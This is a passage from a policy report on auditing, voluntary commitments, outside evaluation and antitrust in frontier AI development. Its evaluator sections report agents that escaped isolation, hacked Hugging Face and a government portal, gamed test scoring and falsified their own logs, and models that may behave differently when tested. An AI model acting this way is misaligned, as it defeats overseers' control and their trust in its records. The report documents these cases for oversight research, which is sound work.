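| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineers, who repeated 20% of readings | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nobody; companies assessed themselves | Each company | Nobody | Members improved no faster than non-members |
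| INPO | INPO | All operators | The NRC, by inspecting the same plants itself | Safety improved greatly, for several reasons |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The seller of the debt | The seller | Few outsiders | Most triple-A mortgage securities from 2006 lost that rating |
| FINRA | FINRA | All brokers | The SEC | Broad coverage, but it missed two huge frauds |

The Accord requires its signers to hire external auditors by December 31. As in Gujarat's old system, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and nobody will repeat the auditor's tests. The Accord is weaker in one way, because its auditors report to the company's board, while Gujarat's had to send their reports to a regulator. The signers are under far more public scrutiny than a textile plant and can easily afford a proper audit, so fabricated results seem unlikely. A more realistic danger is that an auditor will ask easy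 questions in the hope of being hired again.

Without any new law, SAFA could adopt the changes that worked in Gujarat by assigning auditors to its members, paying the auditors from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. SAFA's planners have so far discussed only certifying auditors, which Gujarat's regulator already did before the experiment.

However, a common fund would protect SAFA less than it protects INPO. With equal dues, a member that left in protest would have taken about 4% of the budget from INPO, which had 26 operators, but would take a third from SAFA, which has three founders. INPO's experience suggests that a board full of executives can be strict when its members fear one another's accidents more than one another's success. It isn't clear that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do, so independent board members matter more for SAFA than they did for INPO.

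SAFA also has no regulator like the NRC to back it. Like INPO, it could read out each company's results at a private meeting of chief executives, which might embarrass a careless executive. But years of criticism from INPO's inspectors were not enough to fix the Peach Bottom plant before the government closed it.

The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would be in a stronger position because they would report to the Commerce Department, which could act on their findings. But developers would still choose their own IVOs. Officials could assign them instead without ending all competition, which supporters of IVOs value. The Gujarat bonus suggests that IVOs could compete for higher pay by being accurate, and developers would have no say in who won.

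Back-checks would also have to be more frequent than they were in Gujarat. If each report has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor that files ten false reports has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. An IVO with a single client might file only two reports a year, and if both were false, the chance that officials would check at least one is 36%. With perhaps five developers and two reports each, the department could repeat part of every assessment if it had enough skilled testers of its own.

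## Whether companies keep safety promises that no law enforces

Even an honest auditor hired under the Accord can only compare what a company does with what it has promised. Developers have been making safety promises to governments since 2023, and several groups of researchers have checked whether the companies kept them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits,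 study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company passed an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the text asked. Two of the researchers separately scored 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score across companies was 53%.

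| Indicators passed | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The table omits Adobe, because the score listed for it doesn't match the paper's own averages.)

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Membership may have helped them, or the companies with the most advanced models may have had more to publish and more reason to join.

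Scores varied by promise. Eleven of the 16 companies published nothing to show that they protected their model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they gave the government non-public information. Every company reported what its models could do, but doing so also advertises the models. Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

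These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept excellent security measures secret would get a zero for security. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, since a company could pass by continuing to do what it already did. Some of the promises were too vague to judge. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it, but the Accord's signers haven't promised to do this.

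### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that already had a framework and another 13 that had promised to write one. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published frameworks, so at least five of those 17 still had not published one ten months after the deadline.

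The twelve frameworks promised very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them for the nonprofit SaferAI against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are to be expected when a new industry is held to older industries' standards. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done much better by using measures already in other companies' frameworks.

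Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company had kept its commitments. They graded the documents, not the companies' conduct, so a developer could be more careful than its framework requires, though nobody could hold it to that extra care.

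### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing.

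Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in the areas they knew, and could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. It used the American scale, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 |
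|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Nobody scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

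Mistral, a French company that lets people download and modify its models, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they can download the model. But being able to remove the safeguards also makes a real difference to risk, and releasing open models doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, which covers company structure and whistleblower protection.

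Mistral also didn't answer the survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so nobody can work out how much this affects the results. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

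The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the exact grades. Wang and colleagues used different evidence and a different method but also ranked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three.

### Promises that companies withdrew

A company can revise an inconvenient safety promise instead of breaking it. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

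Competition can weaken a safety promise. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company said it wouldn't do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Even so, if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors in this way.

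The same four companies also used to ban military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those policies and began to seek defense partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic still set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it gave up a Pentagon contract to keep them.

Companies have a reasonable defense for withdrawing a pause pledge. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take its place, and the public may be no safer. Revising a pledge openly is also more honest than secretly ignoring it. But the companies changed their pledges when competition was fierce, which is when the pledges were supposed to matter most. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them.

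### Developers that held back at a cost

In June 2026, the leading developers said they would support a pause only if their competitors, including those in China, stopped too. Two months later, OpenAI announced it had unilaterally paused some of its work.

OpenAI paused AI training partly because of a promise it had already made. Its *Preparedness Framework* required extra safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level of danger. On August 7, the company decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to a pause at that point, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

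OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its internal work, and this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work itself. The company wrote of "great cost and delays". Other work continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

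The second pause was broader. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had also disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers had needed more than two hours to do this on September 20.

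During the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI gives no figure for what either pause cost, and the second may have cost less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training could have freed some computing power for paying customers. Announcing the Astra decision the day before the Accord's signing also helped OpenAI's reputation. Still, the company probably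 did not care only about speed, since it stopped its best models for eleven days.

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved initial training of its next model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

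In each case the company decided for itself how long to wait. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and no outsider had to agree. Both companies were already near the top of the rankings, so their restraint is weak evidence of what other companies would do.

### When breaking a promise pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty would have to be to influence a company that cares only about money. Suppose the company gains G by breaking a rule. Somebody catches it with probability p, and it then loses S. On average, it expects to lose p × S, so it complies when

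p × S > G

A developer might gain $200 million by skipping a month of tests and releasing a model before its rival. That is about a day and a half of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. If the chance of getting caught is one half, the developer's loss when caught must exceed $400 million to outweigh the expected gain. If the chance falls to one in ten, the loss must exceed $2 billion.

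Now suppose that a voluntary body expels the company and some customers will deal only with members. If the company loses $60 million a year in profit for two years before it can rejoin, S is $120 million. Breaking the rule would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught. The table compares this loss with the largest fines in existing laws.

| Penalty | S | Expected loss if p is one half | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
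|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion from a voluntary body (invented) | $120 million | $60 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| EU, company with $5 billion in revenue | $150 million | $75 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| EU, company with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | $750 million | More than 13% |

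California would have to find more than 400 separate violations to reach the necessary $400 million. Only the European fine is large enough, and only for a company with more than about $13 billion in revenue. Regulators also rarely start with the maximum. So a law deters better than a private body only if it provides for large penalties or for something that matters more than a fine, such as the power to take a model off the market.

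A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise before breaking it, and then S is close to zero. Law makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps a separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can most easily withdraw the promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

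### Reputation, staff, customers and lawsuits

If fines and expulsion were all that mattered, OpenAI would have had no reason to pause in September. Other losses can be much larger, and each has its own probability. The company should therefore add them up:

p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … > G

Staff may be the most important source of pressure on companies to keep their safety promises, because they are hard to replace and likely to know about a broken promise before anyone else does. Siddiqui reports that Altman spoke at a staff meeting about a joint pause with rival companies, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Staff pressure works only while employees care about safety.

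Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings when a bad reputation could hurt their hiring or relations with regulators. But some companies evidently don't mind a bad rating. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions of the Future of Life Institute's index but not in 2026, when its grade fell to an F.

Business customers could refuse to buy from a company that breaks a safety promise, particularly if they would be liable for an accident. But many want the most capable model as soon as possible, which can lead them to reward a company for cutting a test short. Insurers would add to the pressure only if they insured the developer and learned that it had broken the promise.

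Lawsuits can cost more than any American fine. Families of people who died by suicide have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed their relatives' self-harm. But such a claim requires a victim, so if a developer skips a test and by luck nobody is injured, there may be no one to sue it.

A hypothetical example shows how much these losses can matter. Suppose a developer that breaks a rule faces a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, an 80% chance of losing $100 million because researchers leave, a 50% chance of losing $150 million in business, and a 10% chance of a $600 million lawsuit. Its expected loss is 0.5 + 80 + 75 + 60, or $215.5 million. A rival whose researchers and customers don't care about safety risks only the fine and the lawsuit, an expected loss of $60.5 million. If each company would gain an amount between those two totals by breaking the rule, the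 first keeps it even though the fine is trivial, and the rival breaks it.

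## What outside evaluators can find out

Fines, resignations and lost customers deter a developer only if somebody discovers what it has done. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and no American law in force gives an outside evaluator the right to see it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let small teams of evaluators look at some of it. The evaluators' reports are the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn and what they are likely to miss.

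### What an evaluator needs

Anyone can test a model that is on the market, but this reveals little about how models behave inside the company that built them. An evaluator needs several other things to judge whether a developer has its models under control.

- Unreleased models are often the most capable. Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, an observer could have argued that progress had hardly sped up apart from one jump. Zvi points out that this argument failed once METR added the company's internal models.
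- Internal logs record what agents did and often the reasoning they wrote along the way.
- Staff know which records exist and what they mean. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used staff interviews and written answers as well as internal documents.
- The company's unredacted safety evidence may show weaknesses that the public version leaves out.
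- A right to publish stops the company from advertising a favorable review and burying an unfavorable one.

The Decoder reports that after a serious incident, METR wants investigators to work out what drove the model's misbehavior and how its training produced those motives. To do so, they would have to rerun the model under different conditions and analyze its training data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

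In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep each agent isolated. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around these controls, compromised some of the company's own research computers and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company's offices. They read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them about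 $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyze the material.

The original plan allowed only two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and the extra time changed their understanding of the incident. At first they thought a name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it usually referred to one agent, which had organized much of the work.

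About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive.

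The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Those that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. Even so, an evaluator can no longer assume that a log accurately records what an agent did.

### What the investigators could not settle

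OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from the final week. Its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they kept compromising its computers after July 13. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months, but in less depth.

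The agreement also limited the investigators to seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. They could ask what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents might have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A regulator would most want those last four questions answered before letting the company resume similar tests.

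The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended its own researchers' access too. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would have behaved well if its tasks had been possible.

To check whether the records were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But they still had to take OpenAI's word that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, so the investigation fell well short of AVERI's highest assurance level, at which auditors can rule out deception by the company.

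The investigators also had to trust an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because three people could not read that much material in six days. The model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was supposed to be analyzing. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" in an interview with The Indian Express. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce the risk of collusion, but the developer might not want to share its logs with a rival's model.

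### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by July 15, including one used only internally. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehavior it knows about would do little harm, and that a severe hidden problem is very unlikely. It expects its safeguards to catch much of what remains.

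*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They found the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

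A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as those abilities improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful aims that the tests missed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model's greater abilities raise the chance that it could cause a catastrophe to 1 in 10, the combined risk rises to 1 in 200, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model's aims.

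The review also shows why evaluators need unredacted evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that the company later promised evaluators. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for its study of automated research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The longer visit allowed METR to be much more specific than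 it had been in October.

The terms of these visits varied a good deal, even within one company.

| Review | People and time | Evidence | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July–August | Three people, six days | Transcripts, messages and staff | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August | Two people, during a three-week pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal that it had |
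| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Three authors | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review; it made no redactions |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | Four people, 11 weeks | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, but METR could say so |

METR has been willing to publish conclusions that its hosts would dislike. In an earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR disclosed the redactions in its November study, but readers could not tell from this whether the missing evidence supported the study's conclusion.

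### Incidents that came to light late

Evaluators can investigate an incident only after somebody notices it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal on June 18 had been looking up public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions. It viewed internal file names and statistics that were not public. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the portal held no individual patients' medical histories or banking details.

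The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to discover it, on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI then took another 30 days to notify the agency responsible, by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

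Even a 72-hour reporting rule, counted from discovery, would therefore have saved only 27 of the 84 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the delay before discovery. The government's systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes further delays among officials in Canberra.

Anthropic also missed an incident for months. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on AI agents, had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and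 found no other case as serious.

The fourth case came to light before METR had analyzed anything, because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to outsiders. Regular outside inspections might bring incidents to light at other companies in the same way. They would work better if developers also had to keep an incident log, as METR recommends, so that inspectors could see which incidents nobody had reported. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told The Indian Express that he could not know whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

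### Why safety is hard to measure

Even with full access, evaluators could not reliably measure some of the risks. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks discussions of auditing have moved faster than the science. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies rarely make claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a test of good behavior only because it learned in training to pass such tests.

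Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its risk report and acknowledges that it may happen more often than the company believes. If a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, more tests of the same kind would not help. Evaluators would learn more from logs of the model's ordinary work, which is another reason to give them access.

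Tests of dangerous abilities are more straightforward. A model that fails every task in a test of building biological weapons is probably too weak to help a terrorist very much. But once a model passes most of the tasks, the test can no longer show that it is safe, and its developer must argue instead that the model would refuse to help or that safeguards would stop it from helping. In its October review, METR found the evidence for such arguments much less convincing.

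Some tests are faulty. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs in OpenAI's July test could not be exploited by the permitted method. If those programs made up the same share of the tasks, a model that followed the rules could score no more than 60% to 70%, and a higher score would be evidence of cheating. Smaller design choices also matter. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question can change results.

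Results also go out of date before evaluators can publish them. METR's two reviews of the August risk report appeared 97 and 113 days after July 15, the cutoff for the models they covered. Anthropic had newer models by then. An audit of the company's general procedures would stay current longer, but it might not reveal a new kind of misbehavior in the latest model.

The tests can be dangerous, since evaluators often run them with the safeguards off. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests in which its models were told they had no internet connection. The company has temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access. This makes an accident less likely, but evaluators also learn less about how an agent behaves online.

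### Who could do the work

Three kinds of organization now examine frontier models from outside, and none of them can demand access.

| | Nonprofits such as METR | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | No fee from OpenAI for the August investigation, but free use of its models | About $10 million a year | About eight times CAISI's budget |
| What it examines | Models, logs, documents and staff, by invitation | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, by agreement | Models before release, by agreement |
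| What the public sees | Reports, after the developer's redactions | Little, since it has stopped publishing its research | Some findings, including an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 |

The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of computing, which equals 4% of CAISI's yearly budget, not counting salaries. The British institute could afford more such investigations, but it has no right to enter an American company. A good regulator would need both CAISI's access to the government's classified expertise in weapons and hacking, which METR lacks, and METR's greater experience investigating agents inside the companies that built them.

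Money would not quickly solve the shortage of people. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the companies and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Mother Jones notes that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, the OpenAI board member. The rules for financial auditors would prohibit many such relationships, but evaluators who applied them strictly would face the same shortage of experts as SAFA.

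SE Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but its reviews still gave the public reasons to doubt Anthropic's evidence, and nobody outside the company could have found those reasons alone. Anthropic has since said that six METR staff will get "employee-like" access, a step toward the permanent evaluators that Amodei wants every developer to admit. These staff will probably notice more than visitors who stay for six days, but they will also depend on Anthropic for their desks and data, so it would help if some of them regularly moved to another company.

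### Trade secrets and spying

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator may later take a job with a rival, for example. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence missing from METR's November report was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face investigators to publish only 30 direct excerpts from its models' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100.

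Spies are also a concern, as they would be for the body Hassabis proposes. A nonprofit that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them and may protect those secrets less well than the companies do.

Physical precautions reduce these risks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had someone accompany the two visiting researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. Such precautions prevent evaluators from copying files, but evaluators can still remember good ideas. AVERI's suggested waiting period between auditing and industry jobs would help with this problem, though it would also make auditing less attractive to people with well-paid alternatives.

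The case for secrecy is much weaker when the reader is a regulator. In that pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A government office could have read all 61 pages in confidence and sent someone to check the fixes. It would need good security, but governments already protect weapons designs and banks' confidential records.

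Compulsory access might make companies less candid, since staff who volunteer information to an invited evaluator may be more guarded with an inspector. But voluntary access can affect the evaluators' own candor. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting and editing they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about offending the company.

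## Competition law and the risk of shutting out rivals

A developer can admit outside evaluators without asking its rivals, but common standards and joint slowdowns require rivals to agree with one another, and American competition (antitrust) law prohibits some agreements of that kind. The law protects customers, who may get worse products if companies stop competing. It also protects competitors, who may be unable to meet safety rules written by the leading developers.

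### How US law treats agreements among rivals

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the Act only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the two tests that courts use.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. They include price fixing and "naked" limits on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

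A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output, because developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner. Amodei has suggested limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, each of which would restrict something developers compete on. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favorably if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own timetable.

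Good intentions are a weak defense under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI developers could still defend a common safety test by arguing that it helps customers compare products. An agreement to slow down together would be much harder to defend, because the main argument for it is that competition itself is too dangerous.

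Joint standards are usually lawful, but companies can abuse them. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor.

| What developers might agree on | Legal risk | Main reason |
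|---|---|---|
| Warning one another about jailbreaks and attacks | Low | Agencies have approved similar sharing about cyberattacks |
| A common test or incident-report form | Low if any developer can use it | It leaves each company free to decide what to release |
| A pass mark for certifying models | Moderate | It can shut out rivals |
| Sharing planned release dates | High | Each company could adjust its plans to the others' |
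| A joint limit on capability or a joint delay | Highest | A court could treat it as a naked limit on output |

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not have to take part in them. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

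Altman was probably right about shared tests and warnings, and Amodei was probably right about a joint slowdown. Amodei described only "some forms of coordination" as legally challenging. But OpenAI's position has become harder to defend since November, when it proposed that all developers stop at common capability limits. That is much closer to a limit on output than talking about safety is.

Officials were unenthusiastic. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called for suspicion, stressing that this was his personal opinion. The combination of requests alarmed him because new regulations could keep competitors out while an exemption let the established companies cooperate.

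Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Two days after Ferguson spoke, he said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a waiver for conversations.

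People in both parties are skeptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

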